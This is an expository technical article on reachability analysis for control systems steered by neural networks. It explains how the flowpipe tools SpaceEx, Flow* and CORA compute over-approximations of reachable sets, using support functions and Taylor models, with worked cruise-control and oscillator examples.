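# Flowpipe tools for systems steered by neural networks: SpaceEx, Flow*, CORA and their use in closed-loop verification

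## The closed loop, the flowpipe and what counts as a proof

A flowpipe is a set of states that contains every state a physical system can reach from a given range of starting points over a given stretch of time. Engineers compute flowpipes to prove that a system with known equations of motion, such as a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump, cannot enter a dangerous state. SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA are three programs that compute flowpipes. Since about 2018, researchers have combined these and similar programs with others that bound the output of a neural network, so that the proof can also cover systems steered by a trained network.

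### The plant and its controller

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes it:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, u is the control input, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The controller is a feedforward neural network, a fixed sequence of layers that each form weighted sums of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, max(y, 0). Once per control period, the network takes x as input and computes u. The plant then runs with u held constant until the next period, an arrangement called sample-and-hold. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each acts on the other.

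Adaptive cruise control is a convenient running picture. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report on a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, and one of its standard problems has a car following another that suddenly brakes. Each car has a position p, a speed v and an acceleration a, which makes six state variables in all, and for each car

dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = a,  da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

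where c is the commanded acceleration and the last term stands for air drag. The actual acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second. The front car brakes with c = −2. For the car behind, c is the output of a network with five layers of 20 neurons each, whose inputs are the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two speeds. The control period is 0.1 s, so at a speed of 30 metres per second the car covers three metres on each command.

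The front car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the rear car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The initial gap is therefore between 79 and 100 m. The property to prove is that the gap stays at or above 10 + 1.4v for 5 s, where v is the rear car's speed. That threshold is about 52 m at the start, so the property is much stricter than avoiding a collision.

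Any such model leaves things out. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan) sets the network's computing time to zero, on the ground that networks respond fast. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a somewhat fuller model, with a preprocessing step (working out a distance from two positions, say) and a postprocessing step that keeps the command within what the actuators can deliver. The proof covers the loop as modelled, with or without these parts. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, does not support sample-and-hold. It handles only continuous feedback, in which u changes at every instant, so its results on the shared problems are for a slightly different system.

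### Reachable sets, flowpipes and soundness

Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time t as all the states the system can be in at t, for any starting state in a set X₀ and any admissible course of the outside disturbances. The reachable set over a time interval is the union of these sets over every instant in it. If there are no disturbances, the starting state determines everything that follows in the closed loop, including every future output of the network. A function Φ, the flow map, then takes a starting state x₀ and a time t to the state Φ(x₀, t), and the reachable set at t is the image of X₀ under Φ(·, t).

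The reachable set can be computed exactly only in rare special cases, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. A method is sound if the sets it computes never miss a reachable state. The whole state space is a sound over-approximation of any reachable set, but it proves nothing, so most of the effort in this field goes into keeping the over-approximation tight without losing soundness.

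A flowpipe is a chain of such sets, one per time step, each covering every instant of its step. This coverage matters because a pendulum can swing out of its permitted range and back between two of the controller's readings. Chen and Sankaranarayanan trace the word to early work by Feng Zhao. Wang and colleagues, for example, call each set in the chain a flowpipe, so what one paper calls a system's "flowpipes" may be what another calls its flowpipe.

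### Why simulation does not settle the matter

The usual way to check a controller is to simulate the loop from many starting states and look for trouble. Chen and Sankaranarayanan use a small hybrid automaton to show what this can miss. A hybrid automaton is a model with a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equation. A thermostat is a simple example, with one mode for heater on and another for heater off. When the state meets a condition called a guard, the system can jump to another mode, and a reset rule may change some of the variables. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's automaton has four modes, three continuous variables and a disturbance ranging from −0.25 to 0.25. They ran 5,000 simulations from random starting states in mode m1, and 6 reached mode m2.

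That is a rate of 0.12 per cent, so a tester who stopped after 500 runs would have about a 55 per cent chance of never seeing m2 and might well conclude that the system cannot reach it. The same survey mentions more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Extra runs lower the risk, but no finite sample can cover the infinitely many states in X₀.

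### Why the answer can be "unknown"

No program can take any closed loop and any unsafe set and always decide correctly whether the loop reaches the set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a trivial plant whose next state is just the network's last output. Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that hold two whole numbers and can add one, subtract one, or jump to another line of the program if a number is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop, which is a classical result. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a given machine. The loop feeds the output back in, so the closed loop runs the whole program and reaches the target set exactly when the machine stops.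 A program that decided reachability for every closed loop would therefore also decide whether any two-counter machine stops. The proof needs only one starting state.

The plant alone can also make reachability undecidable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite earlier results showing that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems with three or more variables, even if the rate of change is constant in each region, and for nonlinear equations without switching.

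Schilling and Zimmermann's result depends on an unlimited number of steps. With a fixed number of steps and their trivial plant, the question becomes decidable, because a ReLU network maps a set with flat faces to a finite union of such sets. Deciding it can still take a lot of computation, since the problem is NP-complete even for a single pass through the network. Real plants are harder still, because the flow map of a nonlinear ODE usually has no closed formula. The practical solution is to fix a time horizon and accept an over-approximation. A proof that the cars keep their distance for 5 s therefore doesn't cover the sixth second, and the analysis can be inconclusive instead of showing that the system is safe or unsafe.

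If the enclosure satisfies the property, then so does every real trajectory inside it, and the property is verified. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never reaches, so the outcome is unknown. Chen and Sankaranarayanan obtained both outcomes when they used Flow* to analyse an automated insulin pump. For one setting of the algorithm, they used the flowpipe to prove that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another setting, they could not establish the bound, but that alone does not show that the bound is violated.

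To call a property falsified, an analyst needs an actual trajectory that violates it, which an over-approximation of many trajectories cannot supply. Simulation can find a candidate, but a simulator solves the differential equation only approximately, so a run that appears to barely violate the property may do so because of numerical error. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the CORA team begins most problems with random simulations. If a run violates the property, the team repeats that single run as a reachability computation, which encloses the numerical error, and only then reports a falsification. If no run violates it, the team attempts a proof.

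### Three kinds of property

Most properties in this field require the system to avoid a set, remain in a set, or reach a set by a deadline. Sasaki and colleagues include problems of each kind.

| Property | Example | Sufficient test on the flowpipe |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a set | The gap between the two cars never falls below the safe distance during 5 s | No set in the chain touches the unsafe set |
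| Remain in a set | A cart on a spring, with a rotating weight inside, keeps all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 s | Every set in the chain lies inside the permitted set |
| Reach a set by a deadline | A wheeled vehicle gets into a small box of positions, headings and speeds around zero within 10 s | At some moment before the deadline, the computed set lies wholly inside the target |

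Remaining in a set is the same as avoiding everything outside it, so those two rows differ only in wording. Reaching a target is harder to show. A flowpipe that merely touches the target does not prove that the system reaches it, because few trajectories, or none, may actually get there. The test in the table is stricter than the property itself, because trajectories might all arrive in time but at different moments, and then no single set in the chain need fit inside the target. Some problems combine these kinds of property, such as a navigation task in the same competition that requires a robot to avoid an obstacle for 6 s and be in the goal region at the end.

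### The general loop

Nearly all the closed-loop tools follow one scheme, set propagation, which Wang and colleagues and Chen and Sankaranarayanan set out in almost the same form. Let X₀ be the initial set and K the number of control periods, 50 in the cruise-control problem. For k = 0, 1, …, K − 1:

1. Bound the network. Compute a set Uₖ that contains the network's output for every state in Xₖ.
2. Run the plant. Compute a flowpipe over one control period, starting from Xₖ, with u constant but unknown within Uₖ.
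3. Add this piece to the flowpipe so far and check it against the property.
4. Take the set at the end of the period as Xₖ₊₁ and go back to the first step.

The plant solver normally divides the control period into several shorter time steps. In the cruise-control problem, the first pass starts with a box of positions and speeds, bounds the acceleration the network could command anywhere in that box, and moves both cars forward by a tenth of a second under every command within those bounds.

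Soundness carries over from one pass to the next. If Xₖ contains every state the closed loop can be in at the k-th reading, then Uₖ contains every command the network can give, the new piece of flowpipe contains every path the plant can take under those commands, and Xₖ₊₁ contains every state at the next reading. X₀ contains every initial state by assumption, so all the sets computed from it are sound too. Much of the scheme's appeal is that an analyst can join a sound network verifier and a sound plant solver, written by different people, without a new proof of correctness.

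The same chain propagates error. If Xₖ is too large, the network's output range over it is too, the plant spreads further under the wider range of commands, and Xₖ₊₁ is larger still. In its simplest form, the loop also discards the link between each state and the command it produced.

### Boxes and the wrapping effect

Some of the error comes from the shapes a program uses to store its sets. The simplest shape is the box, which has one interval for each variable. Boxes take little memory to store and little computation to add. Adding two sets A and B here means taking their Minkowski sum, written A ⊕ B, which is the set of all a + b with a in A and b in B. If the state lies in A and a disturbance can shift it by anything in B, the shifted state lies in A ⊕ B. Adding the end points of two intervals gives their exact Minkowski sum, so [1, 2] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.9, 2.1].

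Rotating a set, however, can require a larger box, because the box's sides must stay parallel to the axes. Rump and Kashiwagi give a simple example in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*: when a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the tightest upright box around it is wider than the square by a factor of √2, about 1.41. Suppose a plant only rotates its states about the origin, as an ideal frictionless spring does with suitably scaled position and speed, and the solver puts a new box around the set after every 45 degrees. At the second step, the solver rotates the whole box, including corners the true set never occupied. The box's width grows from 1 to 1.41, then 2, 2.83 and 4, and reaches 16 after eight steps, or one full turn, when the true set is the original square again.

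This growth is the wrapping effect. Shorter time steps, the usual remedy for numerical error, make it worse in this example. A turn through an angle θ of up to 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. Over a full turn, steps of 10 degrees widen it by a factor of about 199, and as the steps shrink towards zero the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. Althoff and colleagues note that, for linear plants in general, a smaller step no longer reliably reduces the error once a solver simplifies its sets at every step to save memory and time. Flowpipe tools differ largely in what they use in place of boxes.

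### SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA

SpaceEx, short for State Space Explorer, appeared in 2011. Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, describes it on its *SpaceEx* page as an open-source platform for reachability and safety algorithms. According to the tool catalogue of CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, it accepts hybrid automata with linear differential equations and uncertain inputs. The cruise-control plant is just outside this class because its drag term contains v². An analyst could bring it into the class by treating drag as an unknown input between 0 and 0.11, which is sound as long as neither car goes backwards or exceeds 33 m/s.

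Flow* followed in 2013 and handles nonlinear plants directly. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan introduced it in *Flow\** for hybrid automata with polynomial equations. It stores each piece of the flowpipe as a Taylor model, a polynomial with an interval added to cover the error. Two years later, *Flow\* 1.2*, by the same three authors, described an improved version that also performs well on linear systems.

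CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, whose first tool paper dates from 2015 according to CORA's *Publications* page. Of the three tools, it accepts the widest range of plants. *Manual* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2026) lists linear, nonlinear and hybrid systems, discrete-time systems, systems that mix differential and algebraic equations, and, as a separate class, neural network control systems. CORA offers about a dozen set shapes, including the zonotope, which consists of a centre and a sum of line segments and, unlike a box, can be rotated without being enlarged. It also imports SpaceEx models, and neural networks in the common ONNX file format.

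The three tools are not equally active today. Only CORA and JuliaReach entered the linear category of the 2026 competition, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on linear continuous dynamics. In the neural network category, CORA competed under its own name, while a newer tool, CROWN-Reach, used Flow* as its plant solver. SpaceEx entered neither category, but its handling of linear plants is still the easiest way to see how a flowpipe computation works.

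## Linear plants with SpaceEx: support functions and fixed directions

SpaceEx analyses plants whose equation is linear in both the state and the input:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here A and B are fixed matrices, and u may vary in any way within a bounded convex set. Each car in the cruise-control problem fits this form if drag is treated as an unknown input w, because the equation for its acceleration becomes da/dt = −2a + 2c − w. Below, U is the set of all values that Bu can take.

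Linearity makes the flowpipe much easier to compute. Without an input, a plant that starts at x₀ is at exp(Aτ)x₀ after time τ, where exp(Aτ) is the matrix exponential, I + Aτ + (Aτ)²/2 + …. The same matrix moves every starting state, so a program can compute it once and apply it to a whole set. The input's contribution does not depend on the starting state, so the program can compute it separately and add it with a Minkowski sum.

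### From one time step to the next

For a time step τ, the sets must cover the time between the instants 0, τ, 2τ and so on, as well as the instants themselves. Frehse's lecture slides *Verification of Hybrid Systems and Validation of Controllers* (2015) show a computation that uses only those instants and misses a ball's bounce, even in exact arithmetic.

Le Guernic and Girard (2009), in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions*, enclose the whole first step in the set

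Y₀ = CH(X₀ ∪ (exp(Aτ)X₀ ⊕ τU ⊕ αE))

CH stands for the convex hull, the smallest convex set around its contents, and E is the unit ball of whichever norm the analyst uses to measure length. The hull joins the initial set to an approximation of the set at time τ, which would be enough if every trajectory ran in a straight line at constant speed. Trajectories curve, so the second set needs a margin:

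α = (e^(τ‖A‖) − 1 − τ‖A‖)(r_X + r_U/‖A‖)

where r_X and r_U are the greatest lengths of any vector in X₀ and U. The first bracket is what remains of the exponential series after its constant and linear terms. For small steps it is roughly τ²‖A‖²/2, so halving the step cuts the margin to about a quarter.

Each later set follows from the one before it:

Yᵢ₊₁ = exp(Aτ)Yᵢ ⊕ τU ⊕ βE

The margin β is α without the r_X term, because the matrix exponential moves the states exactly and the margin only has to account for the effect of the input. Y₀ contains every state between times 0 and τ, so Y₁ contains every state between τ and 2τ, and so on up to the horizon.

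### Support functions

The recurrence leaves open how to store the sets. Repeated Minkowski sums add faces to a polyhedron until it is too large to handle, and putting a box around it at every step brings back the wrapping effect. Le Guernic and Girard's solution is to store each set through its support function. For a set S and a direction d,

ρ(S, d) = the maximum of d·x over all x in S

If d has length 1, this is how far S extends in direction d, measured from the origin. The support function over all directions determines a closed, bounded convex set completely, and the operations in the recurrence become simple arithmetic:

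| Operation on sets | Support function of the result in direction d |
|---|---|
| Apply a matrix M to S | ρ(S, Mᵀd) |
| Add S and T (Minkowski sum) | ρ(S, d) + ρ(T, d) |
| Take the convex hull of S and T | the larger of ρ(S, d) and ρ(T, d) |

Mᵀ is the transpose of M, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The rule for M holds because d·(Mx) = (Mᵀd)·x. Instead of moving the set and then measuring it in direction d, the program changes the direction and measures the original set. After i steps the recurrence becomes

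ρ(Yᵢ, d) = ρ(Y₀, dᵢ) + Σ [τρ(U, dₖ) + βρ(E, dₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, i − 1

where dₖ is the direction after k multiplications of d by the transpose of exp(Aτ).

Every term on the right measures Y₀, U or E, which the program has from the start. The program never encloses Yᵢ in a simpler shape and carries that shape forward, so the wrapping effect does not arise. For the square rotated in steps of 45 degrees, the program turns only the direction, and the width it measures alternates between 1.41 and 1, which is exact.

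The method also requires little computation. According to *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* (Frehse, 2015), each step in each direction takes one product of an n × n matrix and a vector, one evaluation of the initial set's support function, and one evaluation of the input set's support function.

### One step by hand

Suppose an object's position p and velocity v both start in [0, 1], its acceleration can vary within [−1, 1], and the time step τ is 0.1. For the state (p, v), the matrix exp(Aτ) has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), so it adds 0.1v to the position.

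The direction for the largest position is d = (1, 0). The transposed matrix maps it to (1, 0.1), and the maximum of p + 0.1v over the initial square is 1.1. The input adds at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005, when the acceleration is 1 throughout, so the largest position at the end of the step is 1.1 + 0.005 = 1.105. The smallest is −0.005, which the object reaches if it starts at p = 0 and v = 0 and accelerates at −1 throughout.

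These bounds are exact. Le Guernic and Girard's formulas give slightly looser ones because they replace the exact effect of the input with τU and a margin. In the maximum norm, which takes a vector's largest absolute coordinate, ‖A‖, r_X and r_U all equal 1, β is about 0.0052 and α is about 0.0103. The computed position at the end of the step ranges from −0.0052 to 1.1052. In Y₀, which has to cover the whole step, the position ranges from −0.0103 to 1.1103. The largest position in Y₁ is 1.2265, while the true maximum is 1.22, at time 0.2.

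### Choosing the directions

A program can evaluate the support function in only finitely many directions. Each evaluation gives a flat boundary that the set touches but doesn't cross, and these boundaries form a template polyhedron around it. Box directions run both ways along each axis, so a plant with n variables has 2n of them. Octagonal directions add every combination ±xᵢ ± xⱼ, for a total of 2n². A plant with 6 variables has 12 box directions and 72 octagonal ones, and a plant with 28 variables has 56 and 1,568. The analyst can also supply other directions.

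In the example above, the box directions bound the position p above by 1.105 and the velocity v below by −0.1, which together imply only that p − v is at most 1.205. Adding the direction (1, −1) tightens this bound to 1.095, because the acceleration that raises the position also raises the velocity.

Using more directions can make the analysis much slower. *Towards Efficient Set Representations in SpaceEx* (Frehse, Donzé and colleagues, 2011) reports that on a switched oscillator the running time grows as n³ with box directions and as n⁵ with octagonal ones. Le Guernic and Girard tested both on a navigation benchmark, in which an object crosses a plane divided into cells and steers towards a different velocity in each. With boxes for the sets that cross from one cell to the next, the analysis took 0.11 s on one instance and 0.88 s on a harder one. With octagons it took 10.28 s and 54.77 s,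 but the computed reachable set on the harder instance was much smaller. The support function of a box has a short formula, whereas for an octagon the program must solve a linear optimisation problem at every evaluation. Le Guernic and Girard attribute part of the slowdown to an inefficient link to their optimisation software.

Even with support functions, describing a whole set closely in many dimensions takes a lot of computation, because the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Many properties can be checked without such a close description. In the cruise-control problem, where p₁ is the front car's position and p₂ and v₂ are the rear car's position and speed, the gap is large enough exactly when p₂ − p₁ + 1.4v₂ is at most −10. Checking this condition takes only one well-chosen direction, so an analyst should add the property's directions to the template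 before trying a full set of octagonal ones.

### Switching between modes

SpaceEx also handles hybrid automata with a different linear equation in each mode. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that the state must satisfy for the system to stay there. The analysis keeps a list of sets still to explore and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set from the list and compute its flowpipe until it has left the mode's invariant.
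2. Intersect the flowpipe with the guard of each possible jump.
3. Merge the pieces that can jump into fewer sets, which is known as clustering.
4. Apply the jump's reset rule and keep the part that satisfies the new mode's invariant.
5. Drop the result if earlier sets already contain it. Otherwise add it to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the analysis has reached a fixpoint, and the computed sets contain every state the system can reach at any time. This is a stronger result than a proof up to a fixed horizon, but the list may never become empty.

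Intersection is the weak point of support functions, because computing it exactly requires solving an optimisation problem for every direction. The exact value for S ∩ T in direction d is the lowest value of ρ(S, d − w) + ρ(T, w) over all vectors w. At the guard, SpaceEx therefore switches to template polyhedra, which can be intersected by combining their lists of inequalities. The next flowpipe then starts from a polyhedron that may be too large, so a form of the wrapping effect returns at each jump, but not at each time step.

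Le Guernic and Girard isolated this error by splitting the state space of a five-variable linear system with an artificial guard and using the same equation on both sides. The guard left the true reachable set unchanged, so any growth in the computed set had to come from the treatment of the jump. The computed set did grow, especially when the flowpipe met the guard at a grazing angle. Shorter time steps and more directions reduce the error but cannot remove it completely, because the algorithm takes the convex hull of all the states that cross the guard.

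Clustering increases the error but is hard to avoid. In the switched oscillator, 57 sets can take the first jump, and without clustering each would start its own flowpipe. Even if only two sets from each flowpipe could take the next jump, there could be 2ᵏ flowpipes after k jumps. Frehse and colleagues first merge neighbouring sets into template polyhedra up to a chosen error, then take the convex hull of the resulting polyhedra.

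### PHAVer, LGG and STC

SpaceEx offers several algorithms, called scenarios. The PHAVer scenario is for automata in which each mode sets only constant bounds on the variables' rates of change. It uses exact arithmetic and handles large numbers of modes well, but its operations on polyhedra can take time exponential in the number of variables. Frehse's lecture slides report that PHAVer took between 2 and 21 minutes to analyse a model of a chemical batch plant and its controller, with 266 modes and 8 continuous variables, over an unlimited time horizon.

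LGG, named after Le Guernic and Girard, is the support-function method described above. STC, short for space-time clustering, refines it by treating time as one more variable. In the *Space-Time* paper, Frehse computes for each direction a bound that is piecewise linear in time, instead of one constant per step. Over any time interval where all these bounds are concave, one convex polyhedron in space and time is enough. For a falling object, STC needs eight such polyhedra with an allowed error of 0.1 and two with an allowed error of 1. The allowed error is a hard limit in STC but only a guide in LGG.

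Frehse compared the two scenarios on the oscillator with a chain of filters attached, using box directions plus those of the guards and running each analysis to a fixpoint:

| Variables | LGG, seconds | STC, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 34 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 66 | 27.2 | 45.6 |
| 130 | 388.0 | 182.2 |

STC is faster only on the largest model, where its tighter sets let it stop after 43 rounds instead of 92. Its precision matters more when a system switches often. Frehse also analysed a four-variable voltage converter that switches every 25 microseconds. STC finished in about 900 s, while LGG's sets grew uncontrollably within the first twentieth of the time horizon. This result is relevant to digital control because a model of a sample-and-hold controller also has a jump at every reading.

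In one of Frehse's examples, which is close to the cruise-control problem, three automatically controlled vehicles follow a human-driven leader and exchange data over a network that may fail temporarily. STC analysed the ten-variable model in 182 s with box directions. It proved that the first follower's distance never drops more than 35.442 m below its reference value, so a reference distance above 35.442 m rules out a collision between that vehicle and the leader.

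### The helicopter

SpaceEx's best-known demonstration, presented when the tool was introduced at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2011, is a Westland Lynx helicopter with 8 variables for its flight and 20 for a controller that counteracts disturbances. Even a box of starting states has 2²⁸ corners in 28 dimensions, so simulating just the corners would take about 268 million simulations.

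Frehse and colleagues needed 200 s with the older enclosure of the first step. Its margin α depends on the norm of the whole matrix and is the same in every direction. Their new enclosure interpolates between the sets at the two ends of the step and bounds the error separately for each moment and each variable. Without input, the error is zero at both ends. The new enclosure cut the time to 24 s, and varying the step length automatically cut it to 14 s, with a guaranteed error below 0.025. Frehse's 2015 slides give 5.9 s for the 2011 method on the helicopter with an added clock, so the absolute times are only a rough guide.

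The helicopter model is a closed loop whose plant and controller are both linear, so the controller's 20 variables become extra rows and columns of A. A neural network controller cannot be added to A this way.

### What SpaceEx does in neural network work

SpaceEx cannot read a neural network, but an analyst can keep the network outside and use SpaceEx only for the plant's part of each control period. In the cruise-control problem, the analyst could add the command c as a state variable with derivative zero, so that it stays constant within the period. For plants of this class, *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) also bounds the network's output before the plant's states.

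SpaceEx seems to have been little used as the plant solver in such loops. *Verisig* (2018), an early tool for neural network controllers, cites SpaceEx but runs its case studies in Flow*. Wang and colleagues also cite SpaceEx as earlier work. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) uses a translator to turn a learned driving controller into a SpaceEx model of about 1,500 lines, but that controller is an automaton, not a neural network.

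The other option is to replace the network with a piecewise affine model, which is linear plus a constant in each region. A ReLU network is already piecewise affine, because its output is an affine function of its input once the set of active neurons is fixed. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use this property in *Neural Abstractions* and run SpaceEx itself, but their network approximates the plant, and there is no neural controller. They train a small ReLU network N to approximate a nonlinear f, then use an automated solver to prove that the error never exceeds a bound ε in the region of interest. If the proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample for further training. Once the bound is proved, every trajectory of dx/dt = f(x) in that region is also a trajectory of dx/dt = N(x) + e for some disturbance e no larger than ε. Each feasible pattern of active neurons becomes one mode of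 a hybrid automaton.

This approach was slower than Flow* on two standard models, taking 215 s against 1.3 s for a jet engine and 219 s against 62 s for a steam governor. It did better on models that Flow* struggles with, verifying one with nested functions, on which Flow*'s error blew up, and three with terms such as √x, whose slope is infinite at zero.

The main obstacle to using this translation for controllers is the number of modes. Abate and colleagues used automata with 6 to 32 modes, and they name large numbers of modes as a limit of SpaceEx. A ReLU network with 100 neurons, the size of the cruise controller, could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ modes, one for each activation pattern, although many patterns will be impossible. The translation also assumes that the network acts continuously, while a sample-and-hold controller updates its output only when it samples the state.

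*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) reports running times for a water-tank model with six variables. The whole procedure took 426 s on average, of which SpaceEx took 0.26 s to compute the flowpipe for one second of motion. The paper also treats a plant whose equation was itself a neural network. Flow* took 205 s on the original network, while training and checking a simpler ReLU network and running SpaceEx on it took 18 s in total, but the simpler model was less precise.

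### Model files and maintenance

SpaceEx's file format is used more widely than the program itself. A model is an XML file that describes one or more hybrid automata and how they connect, and the user enters the initial states separately. For their 2019 benchmark collection, *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues converted their plants to this format and supplied the networks in separate files. RWTH Aachen's *Filtered oscillator* page offers the oscillator with up to 34 variables for both SpaceEx and Flow*.

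Verimag lists SpaceEx as actively maintained, with plans for further development, and CPS-VO marks it as active, but neither entry is dated. Before starting a new project, it is worth checking that the current version runs on the intended machine. According to Kekatos's *Running SpaceEx from the terminal*, the executables are for Linux and macOS, and Windows users need a virtual machine. CORA can load SpaceEx model files, so a model can be reused if SpaceEx proves unsuitable.

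## Nonlinear plants with Flow*: Taylor models

SpaceEx can move a whole set forward with one matrix because the plant is linear, but a nonlinear plant has no such matrix. For example, the drag on a car grows with the square of its speed, so the fast end of a set slows down faster than the slow end, and the set changes shape as it moves. Flow* therefore approximates the flow map with a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

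### Taylor models and their arithmetic

Such a pair is a Taylor model. For a function f on a box D, a Taylor model (p, I) consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D

The order of a Taylor model is the highest degree allowed in its polynomial p. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models in the 1990s, and Flow* builds on their method for solving differential equations.

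Raising the order of a Taylor model usually shrinks its remainder. Ábrahám (2015), in *Modeling and Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, shows this for the exponential function on [−1, 1]. A remainder of [−1.8, 1.8] is enough when the polynomial is the constant 1, [−0.8, 0.8] when it is 1 + x, and [−0.3, 0.3] when it is 1 + x + x²/2. Chen (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*, the doctoral thesis behind Flow*, gives a fourth-order model with a remainder of [−0.02266, 0.02266].

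A program builds the Taylor model of a long expression from the Taylor models of its parts. Below, B(p) is an interval that contains every value of p on D, and h is the sum of a polynomial's terms whose degree exceeds the chosen order.

| Operation | Polynomial | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Add (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂) | p₁ + p₂ | I₁ + I₂ |
| Multiply them | p₁p₂ − h | B(p₁)I₂ + B(p₂)I₁ + I₁I₂ + B(h) |
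| Truncate (p, I) | p − h | I + B(h) |
| Integrate (p, I) from time 0 to t, where t is at most δ | the integral of p | [0, δ] · I |

The product rule comes from multiplying out (p₁ + e₁)(p₂ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the unknown errors. Truncation keeps the polynomial small without losing soundness, because the remainder covers the dropped terms. Integration raises the degree, so truncation normally follows. For functions such as sine or the exponential, Flow* first computes a Taylor polynomial and a bound on its error.

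Interval arithmetic is simpler than Taylor models but loses the dependencies between terms. Chen's example is x − x² on [−1, 1], whose true range is [−2, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 1] because it treats x and x² as independent, and it gives [−2, 2] for the equivalent expression x(1 − x). A second-order Taylor model stores x − x² exactly, so only the remainders go through interval arithmetic at each operation.

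### One time step

To find the flow map of dx/dt = f(x), Flow* uses the Picard operator, which turns any candidate g for the flow map into another one:

P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫ f(g(x₀, s)) ds, integrated from s = 0 to s = t

The true flow map is the one function that P leaves unchanged. A time step of length δ then goes as follows:

1. Start with g = x₀ and apply P repeatedly, dropping terms above the chosen order, until the polynomial stops changing. Call the result p.
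2. Guess a remainder interval I.
3. Apply P to (p, I) with Taylor model arithmetic. The result has the same polynomial and a new remainder J. If J lies inside I, the guess is valid. Otherwise enlarge I or shorten the step, and try again.
4. Apply P a few more times to tighten the remainder, if this is worth the computation.
5. Set t = δ. The result is a Taylor model of the state at the end of the step, and the next step starts from it.

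The third step makes the method sound. If P maps every function in the enclosure to a function in the enclosure, Schauder's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the enclosure contains a fixed point of P, which is the solution. The guess needs no separate justification, so it can come from a rule of thumb or from the user.

The equation dx/dt = −x is simple enough to check by hand. Let x₀ lie in [0.9, 1.1] and let the step be 0.1. Picard iteration with order 3 gives first x₀, then x₀(1 − t), then

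p = x₀(1 − t + t²/2)

Another pass would add −x₀t³/6, which has degree 4 (one from x₀ and three from t), so it goes into the remainder. Suppose the guess is I = [−0.0002, 0.0001]. Applying P to p + I gives p again, plus two leftovers:

- The dropped term −x₀t³/6 lies in [−0.000183, 0].
- The integral of the guess, with its sign reversed, lies in [−0.00001, 0.00002].

Their sum, about [−0.000193, 0.00002], lies inside the guess, so the check succeeds. A guess of [−0.0001, 0.0001] would fail, because P would return about [−0.000193, 0.00001].

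At t = 0.1 the Taylor model is 0.905x₀ + [−0.000193, 0.00002], so x lies between 0.8143 and 0.9956. The exact range is 0.8144 to 0.9953. The same Taylor model covers every moment within the step because t is a variable in p, so Flow* doesn't need the separate margin that SpaceEx adds for the time between two instants.

### Where truncation enters

For a nonlinear plant, P has to multiply polynomials, and their degrees rise quickly. In 2012, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, used the example dx/dt = 1 + x² with x₀ in [0, 0.5]. With order 4 the iteration settles after two passes on

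p = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3

Applying P once more means squaring p and integrating. The square has 12 different terms. Only x₀², 2x₀t and t² are of low enough degree to keep, and their integrals are the last three terms of p. The other nine integrate to terms of degree 5 or more. For a step of 0.1, these dropped terms together lie in [0, 0.00165], and the largest, x₀³t², accounts for up to 0.00125.

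A guess of [0, 0.002] then passes the check. Squaring also multiplies the guess by 2p, which adds at most about 0.00025 after integration, so P returns about [0, 0.0019]. The exact solution is tan(t + arctan x₀), and the true error of p is at most 0.00171.

Most of the remainder thus comes from truncation. A higher order would shrink it but allow more terms in the polynomial. A polynomial of order k in m variables can have up to (m + k)!/(m! k!) terms. The cruise-control plant has six state variables, and the command and time bring the total to eight, so the polynomial for each state variable can have up to 495 terms at order 4 and 12,870 at order 8. Flow* also moves every term that stays within [−ε, ε] into the remainder, where ε is a small cutoff threshold.

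Chen also found a way to speed up the repeated use of P. Once the polynomial p stops changing, the program can store the intervals that depend only on p and recompute just the remainders. On a jet engine model with order 11, this cut the time for 100 steps from 312.6 s to 47.3 s.

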